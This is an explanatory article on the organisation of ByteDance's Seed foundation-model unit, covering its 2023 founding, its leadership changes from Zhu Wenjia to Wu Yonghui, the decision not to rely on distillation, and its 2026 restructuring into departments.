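# ByteDance's Seed team: how the foundation-model unit was formed, who leads it and how it is organised

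## How ByteDance created Seed in 2023

Seed is the department that researches and trains foundation models at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and its sister app Douyin. Its models power the Doubao chatbot and the Seedance video generator. Wu Yonghui, who joined from Google DeepMind in February 2025, leads the department as of late 2026. It has about 1,000 staff, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, an overview from the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网).

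A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that many products use or adapt. Developers begin with pre-training, the larger stage, in which the model learns from a mass of general data. Post-training then adapts it to tasks such as conversation or operating software tools. Who controls each stage at ByteDance depends on reporting lines, which formally link managers to their superiors. A solid line gives the superior authority over the manager, while a dotted line only requires the manager to keep someone informed. Employees can look up these lines in an internal system, and some of what outsiders know about Seed comes from employees who told a reporter what they found there, as in the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*.

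ByteDance was founded in 2012 and is based in Beijing, according to The Information's *ByteDance*. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, stepped down as chief executive in 2021, and Liang Rubo now holds the post. Zhang still planned the company's major strategy in the spring of 2023, according to a report by the magazine Caijing, reposted by Wenxuecity (2023). ByteDance then had six business units: Douyin, TikTok, games, Dali Education, the office software Feishu and the cloud business Volcano Engine. A shared technology division built general tools for all of them. Seed and Flow, the AI applications department, are now at the same level as Douyin. So is a unit for AI data and security that the company began to assemble in June 2026, as Cheng reports in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*.

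### The AI Lab

Before Seed, ByteDance had a research department called the AI Lab, which it founded in 2016. Its first head, Ma Weiying, was a former executive of Microsoft Research Asia and reported directly to Zhang. Li Hang took over in mid-2020, according to TAIBO's *Li Hang, the head of ByteAI Lab, has officially stepped down* (2025). Li had joined in 2017 from Huawei, where he ran the Noah's Ark research laboratory.

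The lab mostly worked for existing products. The Chinese outlet LatePost, whose figures 雷峰网 repeats, counted about 100 people in the lab's language group before 2023, of whom only about 10 studied large language models. An employee told Caijing that fewer than 10 did, and that the others worked on translation and on an assistant inside Douyin that warns users about fraud and online abuse. One exception was Zeng Yan, who joined the lab straight from university in 2021 and worked with Li on a model that links sentences to images or to single objects in them. Zeng is now a leading figure behind Seedance.

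ByteDance's rivals had started earlier. Baidu released the first of its ERNIE models in 2019, Alibaba released M6 in 2021 and Tencent released Hunyuan in 2022, all before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year.

### From a dozen people to two departments

Zhu Wenjia, the first head of Seed, later named ChatGPT as the moment when the company understood that AI had entered a new phase, in a December 2026 speech reproduced in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026). Within weeks, in January 2023, ByteDance set up its first large-model team, according to the outlet Tech Planet, as reported in English in Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D*. The search department led the language side, with about a dozen people, and a group that made creative tools led the image side. Both borrowed staff from elsewhere, and the company called Zhu back from Singapore to run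 the effort. On 24 February, TechNode's *ByteDance to emphasize search and imaging as it develops ChatGPT rival* (2023) relayed a report by the business outlet 36Kr that named Zhu as the overseer of both teams.

Zhu was already running ByteDance's large-model effort when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, as 36Kr had named him weeks earlier. This rules out another account, in which the team began as a task force that ByteDance formed under Li Hang after GPT-4's release, and Zhu moved over from search only later. Li may well have led such a group inside the AI Lab, where large models became the language group's main work after January, but if so, it was part of the effort Zhu already ran.

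In early April, Caijing reported that the model work had three technical leaders from different parts of the company, with Zhu first in charge. Xiang Liang, who ran applied machine learning, had his team in Seattle, Li's lab was in Beijing, and Zhu's team was still in Singapore. One employee placed the three on a scale from academic research to business use, with Li at the research end, Xiang in the middle and Zhu at the business end, and said Zhu had all-round experience of engineering and management. Zhu also suited the planned uses, because ByteDance wanted the models first for search in Douyin and TikTok, and the search department reported to him. The company also wanted cheap video for advertisers, who were spending 10 to 20 per cent of their budgets on making clips. Zhu's team had several thousand Nvidia A100 chips, including a batch first meant for the advertising side.

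Zhu had spent his career on search and recommendation, and had never led an AI laboratory. He was an architect in Baidu's search department before joining ByteDance in 2015. He became chief executive of Toutiao, the company's news app, in 2019, and took charge of TikTok's product technology in February 2021. Some web profiles say he came from Google DeepMind, probably through confusion with Wu. Yicai's *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui* describes both men's careers and mentions Google only in Wu's.

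Through the spring and summer the company added managers under or beside Zhu. In March it hired Yang Hongxia, who had led the M6 team at Alibaba. Dong (2023) wrote in *ByteDance hires former Alibaba AI expert to build large AI model* that she led ByteDance's AI Lab and reported to the vice-president Yang Zhenyuan, while Caijing put her in Xiang's team. Caijing's account is more likely, at least about the lab, because Li remained its director until 2025. In July Lu You, who ran Douyin's social features, moved to the model team under Zhu, according to a Tech Planet report cited in TechNode's *ByteDance's LLM team appoints new head from Douyin* (2023), which noted that ByteDance had not confirmed it. Volcano Engine might have become a competing model builder inside the company, but its president said in April that it would sell computing power to model developers and not build a large model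 of its own, as Lv (2023) reported in *ByteDance's Cloud Computing Unit Volcano Engine Says It Won't Develop Large AI*.

The first product began as an internal test. In June a company spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that employees were trying a chatbot code-named Grace (*TikTok Owner Tests ChatGPT-Style Bot After Joining China AI Race*, 2023). ByteDance had still not announced a model. Its Skylark model (Yunque in Chinese) became publicly known only in August, when it appeared on the first list of models to clear China's interim rules for generative AI services, according to 中国电子报 (China Electronics News, 2023). On 17 August the company opened Grace to the public as Doubao, which ran on Skylark.

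36Kr reported on 27 November that ByteDance had created a department called Flow for AI applications, the first two being Doubao and its overseas counterpart, Cici. ChainCatcher's *ByteDance has established a new AI department called Flow* (2023) repeats the names that 36Kr gave: Hong Dingkun as technical head and, on the business side, Zhu Wenjia, "the head of the Byte large model team". So at first Zhu Wenjia was responsible for both the models and the applications. Tech Planet described Flow as a merger of the earlier model team with other units. It also named a third leader, Zhu Jun (not to be confused with Zhu Wenjia), a founder of the app Musical.ly, as in charge of Flow's products. Zhu Jun later ran the whole department, and TAIBO's *ByteFlow team adjustment* dates his responsibility for AI products back to March 2023.

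Seed does the research and trains the models, while Flow turns them into applications and looks after the users. In early 2024, Flow had about 50 people working on Doubao and Cici. In practice, neither side depended wholly on the other. Flow's overseas products ran on foreign companies' models at that time, and Douyin, the CapCut video editor and the e-commerce business were all building their own AI features. Volcano Engine later began selling outside businesses access to Seed's models. Seed also did not gather all of its own training data. According to Cheng, Fu Yue, an early member of TikTok, set up a team in 2023 to support overseas products, and that team later took over buying and checking data for Seed.

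The arrangement separated Seed's work from product schedules. In *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, 36Kr reporters 邓 and 张 (2026) write that Seed has been a separate organisation since its founding, that its head reports directly to the top of the company, and that its staff have their own incentive scheme, in what the reporters call "Doubao shares".

### Which date counts as the founding

Sources differ on when in 2023 ByteDance created Seed. The South China Morning Post says early 2023, following the success of ChatGPT, while Cheng writes in 36Kr that ByteDance created Seed and Flow at the end of the year. The team's GitHub profile gives only the year (ByteDance Seed, 2025).

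The early date almost certainly refers to the team that Zhu took over in January or February. 36Kr had reported on the team by 24 February, Caijing wrote in April that ByteDance had begun to assemble it at the start of the year, and Tech Planet later gave the date as January. But it was not yet a department. Its members were spread across search, applied machine learning and the AI Lab, at three sites, and the press called it the large language model team. Pandaily's version of Tech Planet's long account of early 2024 goes through the company's AI groups and never uses the name Seed.

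The best reading is that Seed began as a team in early 2023 and became a top-level department around the end of that year. The later date fits better with the claim that Seed was separate and reported to the top from its first day, which was not true of the staff borrowed in the spring. However, the evidence from the time concerns Flow, and the late-2023 date for Seed itself rests on what 36Kr wrote in 2026. The company gives only the year 2023, which is consistent with both dates.

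The AI Lab's language group and its video-generation project, PixelDance, moved to Seed one after the other, starting in 2023, and Li reported to Zhu from 2024, according to TAIBO. The rest of the lab followed in 2025.

### Liang's complaint and the first recruits

On 30 January 2024 Liang told the annual staff meeting that ByteDance had been slow. "We are not sensitive enough to external changes," he said, according to the English version on the portal NetEase (网易). His evidence was that the company's half-yearly technical reviews had not discussed GPT until 2023, although OpenAI built the first model of that name in 2018. Lim (2024), in *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave*, instead reports him as saying that staff only began to talk about ChatGPT in 2023. That would be a much milder charge, since ChatGPT was only a month old when 2023 began. The complaint about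 GPT is consistent with the AI Lab having only a handful of people working on language models. Liang also warned that inefficiency could make ByteDance a "mediocre organization", and cited a task that managers had estimated at 1,000 days of work, then at 15 after a review.

By then the company was already hiring heavily, and Zhang was doing some of the recruiting himself. Staff had noticed him reading AI papers in the spring of 2023. From the fourth quarter he met researchers often, LatePost reported. An investor cited in Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research* described one-to-one visits to researchers who had written important papers, some of whom had not yet finished their doctorates. The South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance* counted more than 300 openings in generative AI on ByteDance's website in early 2024, including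 over 100 for work on large language models.

ByteDance created Top Seed in 2024 for its youngest candidates, and offered some new PhDs a million yuan a year or more, according to 雷峰网. A later edition is open to final-year doctoral students and research interns, with "no background limits", according to ByteDance Seed's *Top Seed Talent Program* page. Qin Yujia, who worked on models that operate a computer by reading its screen, was one of the first to join through the programme, in July 2024. Two years later he was running one of Seed's departments.

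The senior hires came from competitors:

- Jiang Lu, who had led the research on Google's video model VideoPoet, arrived in February 2024, as GMT8 Press' *ByteSeed has seen another core member leave* (2025) records. He worked on a video model called Seaweed while the PixelDance group pursued the same goal by another technical route. He left for Apple in 2025.
- Huang Wenhao, a co-founder of the Beijing start-up 01.AI, joined in August 2024 and reported to Zhu. His first job was planning and managing technical projects, according to 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组*, an article on the business site TMTPost.
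- Zhou Chang, one of the technical leaders of Alibaba's Tongyi models, also moved in 2024. TechNode's *ByteDance recruits Alibaba's large model leader amid dispute* (2024) relays press reports of an eight-figure annual package, a rank two levels above his old one, and more than ten colleagues who came with him into senior posts.

Zhu thus began 2025 with Li, Xiang and Huang all reporting to him. Within two months all three had a new superior, Wu Yonghui.

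## How Wu Yonghui became the sole head of Seed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek's app led Apple's free download charts in China and the United States on 27 January. A day later it overtook Doubao, which had led the Chinese market in the last quarter of 2024. On 13 February Liang Rubo told a company-wide meeting that R1's method was not new, because OpenAI had released o1, a model of the same kind, the previous September. According to *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage* (Lv, 2025), he said ByteDance had recognised this major shift but responded too slowly.

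A year earlier Liang had complained that the company failed to notice GPT. This time, he said, it noticed but still fell behind. In the December 2026 speech that 王 reproduced, Zhu Wenjia similarly said that the leading foreign labs had already bet in the second half of 2024 on giving models more computation when they answer, and that AI then improved at programming faster than Seed expected.

At the same meeting, Liang set ByteDance a new goal for 2025, which was to pursue the upper limits of "intelligence" and stop chasing the daily users of any one product, including Doubao. An insider cited in Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* said that ByteDance's voice model had done best, its video model was below world class and its language model was average. The insider thought that this and the failure to keep up with DeepSeek were probably a key reason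 for hiring Wu Yonghui.

DeepSeek probably did not prompt ByteDance to hire Wu. He reportedly started on 17 February, less than three weeks after DeepSeek passed Doubao, and a company rarely recruits a Google vice-president that fast. ByteDance had probably approached him before R1 came out, because its language model was already mediocre. R1 may have affected how much power he received on arrival more than it affected the decision to hire him.

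### From search ranking to Gemini

Wu studied at Nanjing University and received his doctorate from the University of California, Riverside, in 2008, according to Tech Buzz China's *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026). He joined Google that September as an engineer working on web search ranking. He moved to Google Brain, the company's deep-learning team, in January 2015 according to his Google Research profile, *Yonghui Wu*, or in 2014 according to Yicai.

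His best-known work there is the translation system he led. Google's previous, phrase-based system translated a sentence in fragments and joined them up, while the new one used a neural network to translate the whole sentence. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports roughly 60 per cent fewer errors than the old system on several popular language pairs, based on side-by-side comparisons by people. Much of the paper is about engineering. The team split words into smaller pieces to handle rare ones, spread the training over many processors so that it took about a week, and stored the model's numbers at lower precision to make it fast enough for a public product. Seed needed the same mix of skills in 2025, because it had to invent methods and complete very large training runs.

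Google made Wu a Google Fellow, a title for its most distinguished engineers, and in September 2023 made him a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. There he worked on Gemini, Google's main family of models. The Information calls him one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini, while Tech Buzz China says only that he took part. He was certainly senior in the project, but nothing suggests that he ran it alone.

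Wu and Zhu both began in search. Wu moved into deep learning about ten years before joining ByteDance, while Zhu came to it through product management.

### Two heads in February 2025

Wu reported to Liang from the start, two ByteDance employees told The Information. A new head of research would normally have reported to Zhu, who ran the department. Liang's other direct reports included all the company's top executives and Shou Zi Chew, the head of TikTok. A ByteDance management chart that The Information updated that March lists 12 people at this level.

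Employees with access to the internal system also told the South China Morning Post that Li Hang, Xiang Liang and Huang Wenhao now reported to Wu instead of Zhu. Li was head of research, and Xiang had led the development of the Doubao language model. Huang's work then shifted towards testing and evaluating models.

News outlets disagreed about how this affected Zhu's role. Pandaily relayed a report by the Chinese outlet GenAI that Wu would replace him as head of Seed. According to TechNode's summary of a report by the business outlet Jiemian, Zhu still led Seed, and Wu's role was similar to a chief scientist's, overseeing the infrastructure and algorithms for large models. ByteDance said that Wu would focus on basic research and Zhu on applications of the models, and that both belonged to Seed and reported to Liang.

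Pandaily attributes this version to the company. Yicai and TechNode attribute almost the same words to unnamed sources, and Yicai added on 21 February that ByteDance had not officially responded to the rumours. The most likely explanation is that the company gave several outlets the same account and let some of them print it without naming the company as the source.

That account was accurate but left out the transfer of people. Zhu stayed in Seed and still reported to Liang, so GenAI was wrong to say that Wu had replaced him as head of the whole department. But Zhu had lost the leaders of research and of the main language model. Jiemian's description of a chief scientist working beside a department head doesn't fit that either, because a chief scientist need not manage anyone. Seed had two heads from February, which is also how 雷峰网 describes it in a December 2026 article.

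None of these outlets explained where basic research ended and application began. Post-training is hard to assign to either because it determines both how capable a model is and how it behaves inside Doubao.

### The last of the AI Lab, and October 2025

Around the time Wu arrived, Seed also absorbed what remained of the AI Lab. 雷峰网 lists the remaining fields as AI for science, robotics and Responsible AI but gives no exact date for the merger. By Zhu's account, the science group was ByteDance's oldest effort in its field, with work on drug discovery and molecular simulation from about 2020. Seed's robotics work now centres on the GR series of models, which are designed to help a robot interpret its surroundings and follow instructions to grasp or move things.

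Li had reported to Zhu since 2024, so the lab was already under the head of Seed before the merger. In 2025 it stopped being a separate unit and came under Wu. The merger also put the Responsible AI team inside the department whose models it was meant to make safer. ByteDance moved the team into a new alignment department in October 2026.

Wu interviewed more than 100 core researchers individually in his first months, LatePost reported, as cited by 雷峰网. He found many talented people, but their groups worked badly together. ByteDance had let teams try competing technical approaches and then chosen between them based on results. This is useful when nobody knows which approach will work, but it is less suited to training one very large model, because the data, algorithms and computing systems come from different groups and a fault in any of them can delay the whole training run.

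In October 2025 Zhu began to report to Wu instead of Liang, according to two articles from late 2026, 雷峰网's overview and *字节Seed大重组*. Neither names a source for this, and both appeared about a year after the change, but what happened later supports them. *字节Seed大重组* lists Zhu as the head of one of several departments under Wu, and when Zhu spoke in public in December 2026, 王 introduced him as a person responsible for post-training. Tech Buzz China still described Wu as head of foundational research in June 2026, but that is the title of his first appointment and probably out of date.

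| | Late 2023 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | At Google | Liang Rubo | Liang Rubo |
| Zhu Wenjia | Top management | Liang Rubo | Wu Yonghui |
| Li Hang | Unclear (Zhu Wenjia from 2024) | Wu Yonghui | Unclear (gave up the AI Lab post in 2025) |
| Xiang Liang | Zhu Wenjia, for model work | Wu Yonghui | No change reported |
| Huang Wenhao | At 01.AI | Wu Yonghui | No change reported |

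*Superiors of five leading figures at Seed.*

A dispute at the end of 2025 suggests that Wu was by then helping to decide how Seed used its computing power for video as well as language. Zeng Yan, of the video team, wanted the next video model to have at least 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Some colleagues feared the cost and the risk of failure and wanted to train a 100-billion-parameter model first. The question went to a formal review inside Seed, where Wu and Zhou Chang, who ran image and video generation, supported the larger model, according to a 36Kr report cited by 雷峰网.

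Sources disagree on how many people he manages. 雷峰网 puts the number at about 1,000 and Tech Buzz China at around 1,500, while 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？* says that Seed had just over 300 regular employees in 2025. The lowest figure may leave out interns, contractors or whole teams, but 钛媒体 does not say who was counted.

### Liang's goals and Zhang's control

Liang is Wu's formal superior and chairs ByteDance's board. His public statements about the company's goals have shifted since February 2025. At the first staff meeting of 2026, on 29 January, he chose climbing the peak as the theme of the year and said that in the short term the peak was the assistant app, Doubao, and its sister app, Dola. That sounded like a return to the product targets he had set aside the year before. In June he told a Volcano Engine conference that ByteDance had narrowed its business to concentrate on AI, and within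 AI on making the models more capable, according to 快科技 (2026), in *字节跳动梁汝波：攀登AI高峰是字节当下最重要的事情*. The two statements are compatible if better models are the way to a better assistant, but they imply different priorities for Wu's researchers when a product team wants something quickly.

Zhang Yiming has no formal place in this hierarchy. After stepping down as chief executive, he also gave up his post as legal representative of the Beijing company that holds many of ByteDance's patents, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming relinquishes another corporate role*. By March 2025 he had no executive title or board seat. But his shares carry extra votes that, according to The Information's chart, give him control of the company. He can therefore replace Liang, who can direct Wu.

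Zhang has taken a close interest in Seed. He recruited researchers himself, and in July 2026 he spoke at an internal Seed meeting about how the team should train its models. The popular claim that he gives half of his time to Seed comes from Xu Xin, the founder of the investment firm Capital Today. On a podcast, she urged the head of a robotics start-up to do less routine management and pay more attention to technology, and said that Zhang put 50 per cent of his time into Seed even though Douyin was an enormous business. 钛媒体 built an article on the remark without explaining how she knew. The figure was an investor's way of illustrating her advice and should carry no weight.

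### The decision not to distil

That meeting was about distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A lab can use it to catch up at low cost because the stronger model can already produce good answers. Zhang told the team that it would not rely on the method, even if that meant falling behind for a time, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026), which relays a Chinese report. TechNode points out that this was not a companywide ban on every form of distillation. ByteDance's stated reasons concern learning from other companies' models, but a lab can also distil its own large model into a smaller one that costs less to run.

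On 6 August Liang defended the same policy before the whole staff. He said that Doubao had stayed competitive with consumers and that the Seedance video model was still among the best in the world, but that the leading foreign language models had pulled further ahead in the first half of 2026. ByteDance would keep developing its own models and accept being behind for a while. He dismissed as guesswork a press report that outside pressure had forced the company into this, and said the real reason was to build a sound technical base for the long term. 东方财富网's *直面大语言模型被海外SOTA拉开差距 字节跳动梁汝波：坚持自研 接受短期落后* (2026) reports his remarks and also gives a version of Zhang's words, in which Zhang was prepared to see Seed fall behind its main *domestic* competitors. This is a larger sacrifice than the one Liang described, since a user in China who finds Doubao lacking can easily switch to another Chinese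 chatbot.

Zhu explained the technical reasons in December. He agreed that distillation was the easiest route to a strong model within a few months, but gave two arguments against it. One is that he expects models to do more of their reasoning in internal states that nobody can read as text, so the reasoning a competitor can copy will become stranger and less useful.

The other concerns how a team learns from its own work. If Seed added good distilled data in post-training, say a few trillion tokens (the small units of text that models train on), the model would improve quickly. But the team could no longer tell whether its pre-training had been good or bad, because the borrowed data would hide the difference. After some years, the team would have strong models but know little about how to make one.

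This argument is the better of the two, but it is not conclusive. A lab can test a model before post-training begins, and Zhu cited one such measure later in the speech when he said that Seed's pre-training loss, the error in predicting training data, had fallen fairly fast in 2026. But an early test can't fully show how well the model will reason or use tools after post-training, so the team does need a clean result at the end to judge those abilities. The case for abstaining thus depends on how much Seed learns from those final results and whether ByteDance can accept the delay.

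The delay may be long. Zhu said ByteDance was fairly far behind the leading labs. Citing industry guesses, he estimated that those labs pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use, and thought at least half of that data might be synthetic, meaning written by models. A lab might have to generate 1,000 trillion synthetic tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones. In response, Seed plans to train a larger base model next and to build and buy more data.

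The accounts of the decision in TechNode and 东方财富网 quote Zhang and Liang but do not mention Wu. He may well agree with the decision or have proposed it, but Zhang, the founder, told Wu's department which training method it would do without, and Liang, the chief executive, told the staff to be patient with the results. ByteDance has concentrated its resources on Seed so fully that it invests in no other developer of general-purpose models, Zhu said, and it therefore has no stake in a competitor to fall back on if Wu's department stays behind.

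## How Seed divides its research, and the regrouping of 2026

Wu's department works on far more than the language model behind Doubao. On its GitHub profile, ByteDance Seed lists its fields as large language models, speech, vision, world models, AI infrastructure and "next-generation interfaces". A world model predicts how a scene will change, for instance after a robot moves an object. AI infrastructure means the computing systems that train and run the models.

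By May 2026, the *LLM* page on the department's website listed eight teams: language models, infrastructure, vision, speech, multimodal interaction and world models, AI for science, robotics, and Responsible AI. The GitHub profile lists none of the last three, which are the fields Seed took over with the rest of the AI Lab in 2025. That merger is the most likely reason for the difference, though the profile's list ends with "and more" and may just be incomplete.

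Keeping research divided by subject has become harder because a single model can now take in text, pictures and sound together. Seed was preparing data for such a model, Omni, in August 2026. Other projects remain quite separate, such as SeedFold and SeedProteo, which are for predicting and designing protein structures. 雷峰网 notes that this research still needs laboratory experiments to show whether it works.

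Seed has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States, the same three countries where Zhu, Xiang and Li had their teams in 2023. The American sites do some of the central work. In 2026 Seed advertised jobs in San Jose for researchers in language models and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful outputs). It also advertised post-training internships in San Jose and Seattle.

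Estimates of Seed's size conflict, but 雷峰网's figure of about 1,000 people is the most recent and probably the best. The lowest, just over 300, may come from misreading a June 2025 headline on the news site DoNews. It mentioned an expansion that might exceed 300 people, which could mean growth by 300 or to 300. The count also depends on who is considered a member. According to 36氪's *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」*, more than a thousand people evaluate data for Seedance alone. They can't all belong to a department of 1,000 that also trains language models and robots.

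### Seed Edge and the three layers

ByteDance launched Seed Edge, a programme for long-term research, in January 2025, a few weeks before Wu arrived. TechNode, citing LatePost, contrasted it with the company's earlier habit of developing models quickly with fewer resources. TechNode listed five topics: "inference", perception, the joint design of models and hardware, model architecture, and learning methods. The Chinese word for inference also means reasoning, and Seed's own English page about the programme, *Seed Edge*, uses "reasoning". That page now has four headings, including one for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Learning during use comes under reasoning.

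Unlike most ByteDance employees, researchers in the programme have no half-yearly reviews and no OKRs, the stated objectives and measurable results that many technology companies use. Seed also allocates computing power to each research project separately. Both rules remove a reason to choose safe topics. A researcher who is reviewed every six months will prefer work that can be finished in that time, and a long-term project that shares chips with a product model will usually lose them when a release is due.

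The LoopLM project studies language models that run their internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Zhu expects this kind of hidden reasoning to become more common.

During 2025 Seed sorted all its research into three layers. Edge covers long-term exploration, Focus covers the next generation of models, and Base covers the training and delivery of the current one. The layers differ in how soon a product needs the result, so in principle a specialist in vision or language could work in any of them. Wu also had the teams share data and code. LatePost, as cited by 雷峰网, reported that some teams had met only once every three months. They now gave monthly reports, and several core teams spoke roughly every two weeks.

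### Doubao 2.0 and Seedance 2.0

Despite these changes, Seed had a serious delay in the second half of 2025 while training Doubao 2.0. Training became unstable, meaning that adjustments that should have reduced the model's errors began to increase them, and at one point the team could hardly continue. The risk of instability tends to grow with a model's size. Several groups spent about three months changing the model's architecture and training data, and ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 just before the Spring Festival of 2026.

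A LatePost podcast interview with Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left in June 2026, suggests why such problems took so long. Gu said that some technical solutions had been proposed months earlier, but the team chose them only after long discussion and testing. Gu may not have been describing this particular failure, and it is sensible to test an idea before committing a large training run to it. But if the groups responsible for the data, the architecture and the computing systems must each be convinced separately, it can take a long time to adopt a good idea, even when everyone meets every two weeks.

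The video team settled its dispute over the size of Seedance 2.0 more quickly. 36Kr reported that Zeng Yan first proposed the 200-billion-parameter model at a team dinner and then sought the computing power for it. Zhou Chang and Wu backed her. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and it drew wide attention.

Seedance's success doesn't prove that the larger size was necessary, since there is no account of a 100-billion-parameter version for comparison. According to 36氪, several people in the industry credit the data instead, and each Seedance algorithm engineer was often supported by more than ten data staff. The case does show that Seed could decide quickly when one person made a definite proposal and the two managers above her agreed. The language model had no such short chain of approval, because its data and post-training were spread over several teams.

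### Four departments in August 2026

In mid-August 2026 Seed regrouped its foundation-model team. All four department heads report to Wu. The fullest account in English, a machine translation on the site of the broker Webull, gives one head's name as "Lee Sung-gang". The Chinese article *字节Seed大重组* gives it as 李成刚 (Li Chenggang).

| Department | Head | Where its staff came from | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
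| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang (李成刚) | Data teams for text, programming, visual understanding and speech | Data for Omni and for very large models |
| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu (唐晟宇) | Teams in post-training, reasoning and visual understanding | Reinforcement learning to raise the model's general ability |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia (秦禹嘉) | New department | Agent models, especially for office tasks |
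| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia (朱文佳) | The former Application Team | Conversation models for consumer products |

*The four departments of Seed's foundation-model team in August 2026.*

Zhu's department was an existing team with a new name, although TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes all four departments as new. Horizon RL was probably not wholly new either, because the Chinese web page of Seed's language-model team, also titled *LLM*, already had a research heading called "Horizon", which covered long reasoning, memory and agents that plan. The reports call the four "first-level" departments, which refers to their rank inside the foundation-model team. Seed itself is a first-level department of the whole company.

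The regrouping separates two kinds of post-training. Horizon RL tries to improve the model's general reasoning, and the two product departments then prepare versions for release. These departments are better distinguished by whether they handle tasks (Qin's) or conversation (Zhu's) than by their customers. According to Webull, Qin's serves business customers and Zhu's serves consumers, but Qin's also supplies models for tasks in Doubao and Dola. A Doubao user who asks for a spreadsheet and then wants to talk about it may need the work of both departments.

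None of the four runs pre-training itself, though Li Chenggang's department prepares the data for it. Xiang Liang is probably responsible for designing and training the models, at least the largest ones. A DoNews headline of 7 August named Xiang and Shen Ke as the leaders of a possible model with more than 5 trillion parameters, which ByteDance was still discussing.

Zhu's department, which turns Seed's base model into smaller models that Doubao can use directly, began to shrink within weeks. The post-training staff merged several of these models into one around June, and by September there was less demand for the department's work, according to a LatePost report relayed by DoNews. Some staff moved to Horizon RL and to Qin's department, and the person in charge of combining the conversation models changed twice in a month.

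ByteDance denied cuts at Doubao, but the denial concerned a different part of the same LatePost report, about a product team outside Seed, according to 字母榜's *“豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (2026). Liu Xing, the app's head of public relations, said that the team had fewer than 50 people, that the changes affected 11 of them, and that three left the company. Liu didn't directly address Zhu's department, so the denial doesn't contradict the report about it, though LatePost is the only source. Some of the Chat staff moved again in October, when Seed created a fifth department, for alignment.

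Zhu, who ran all of Seed until early 2025, now heads one of several departments under Wu, and that department is losing staff. It still matters commercially because Doubao has more than 200 million daily users. But ByteDance's priority has moved towards agents and office work. Qin, who joined only in July 2024, is responsible for both.

### The teams outside the four

The four departments leave out most of Seed's work on images, video and the physical world. Zhou Chang led much of this work until the summer. He started in 2024 with multimodal interaction and world models, took over visual generation in 2025, and added robotics in the spring of 2026. Li Hang, the former head of the AI Lab, had led the robotics team until then and became an adviser on academic collaborations, according to LatePost, as reported in AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Reportedly Restructures Seed Architecture, Further Centralizes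 Mgmt of Robotics R&D Resources*. Robotics was the only part of the lab he was still known to manage.

The August regrouping moved some of Zhou's research on models that understand both images and text into the main language-model organisation, according to 雷峰网, which cites press reports. A 36Kr article from 25 August, after the regrouping, seems to contradict this, as it still describes him as in charge of multimodal models, world models, visual generation and robotics. But that description probably dates from July. The article is mainly about a self-driving project in Zhou's world-model team, and DoNews had already reported that project on 13 July, along with ByteDance's denial that it planned a driving business.

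AI for science, speech research and the infrastructure teams also seem to have stayed outside the four departments, although the staff who prepared pre-training data for speech moved to Li Chenggang. At the same time, Seed appointed separate heads for AI security and some other exploratory fields, but Webull doesn't name them.

### Serving models to customers

In November 2026 Seed gained a group of engineers who keep models running for paying customers. They came from Volcano Ark, the platform on which Volcano Engine offers models as a service. A customer's software sends a request to a model on ByteDance's computers and receives the answer. DoNews reported on 24 November that an internal notice had moved the platform's developers into a new second-level department, Seed Model-MaaS Infra, and renamed the platform Seed MaaS. Volcano Engine kept sales and delivery to customers.

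Wu Di still leads the platform. He reports directly to Xiang Liang and has a secondary reporting line to Tan Dai, the head of Volcano Engine. If a large customer wants a new feature while Xiang needs the same engineers to prepare the next model, Xiang can decide, and Tan is only entitled to be informed. In July ByteDance had put Tan in charge of marketing, sales and customer service for all its cloud models and software, including Feishu, according to 凤凰网科技. Together, the two changes put the engineers under the people who make the models and left the selling to Tan.

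This makes good technical sense because a model's design largely determines how much memory and computing power each answer takes, so the people who design it benefit from working closely with those who serve it. But ByteDance had originally kept Seed apart from product schedules, and the transfer weakens that separation. A fault in a service that outside businesses pay for will usually be more urgent than an experiment. The risk is greatest for Xiang, who may have to manage both the service and the largest training runs.

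### Less overlap, at what cost

*字节Seed大重组* presents the new structure as an industrial production line that merges similar work and reduces overlap. The claim is convincing for data. Four groups had been preparing pre-training data for text, code, images and speech. A model that learns from all of these needs them in compatible forms and sensible proportions, which is easier to settle under one head than under four.

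The case for the regrouping is weaker for post-training, which three departments now share. Staff moved between them so soon after the regrouping that Seed seems to have misjudged the amount of work, though the moves also show that people can change departments fairly easily. Some overlap may remain even in data, because a new company-wide data unit also buys, cleans and synthesises training data.

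The article's further claim, that the production line can withstand the failure of any single part, is almost certainly wrong. If a single department supplies data for every model, its mistakes can reach all of them, whereas a mistake by one of several teams preparing data separately may spoil only one model. Duplication is wasteful, but it gives a laboratory a second attempt at a problem, and ByteDance used to rely on this when it let teams compete.

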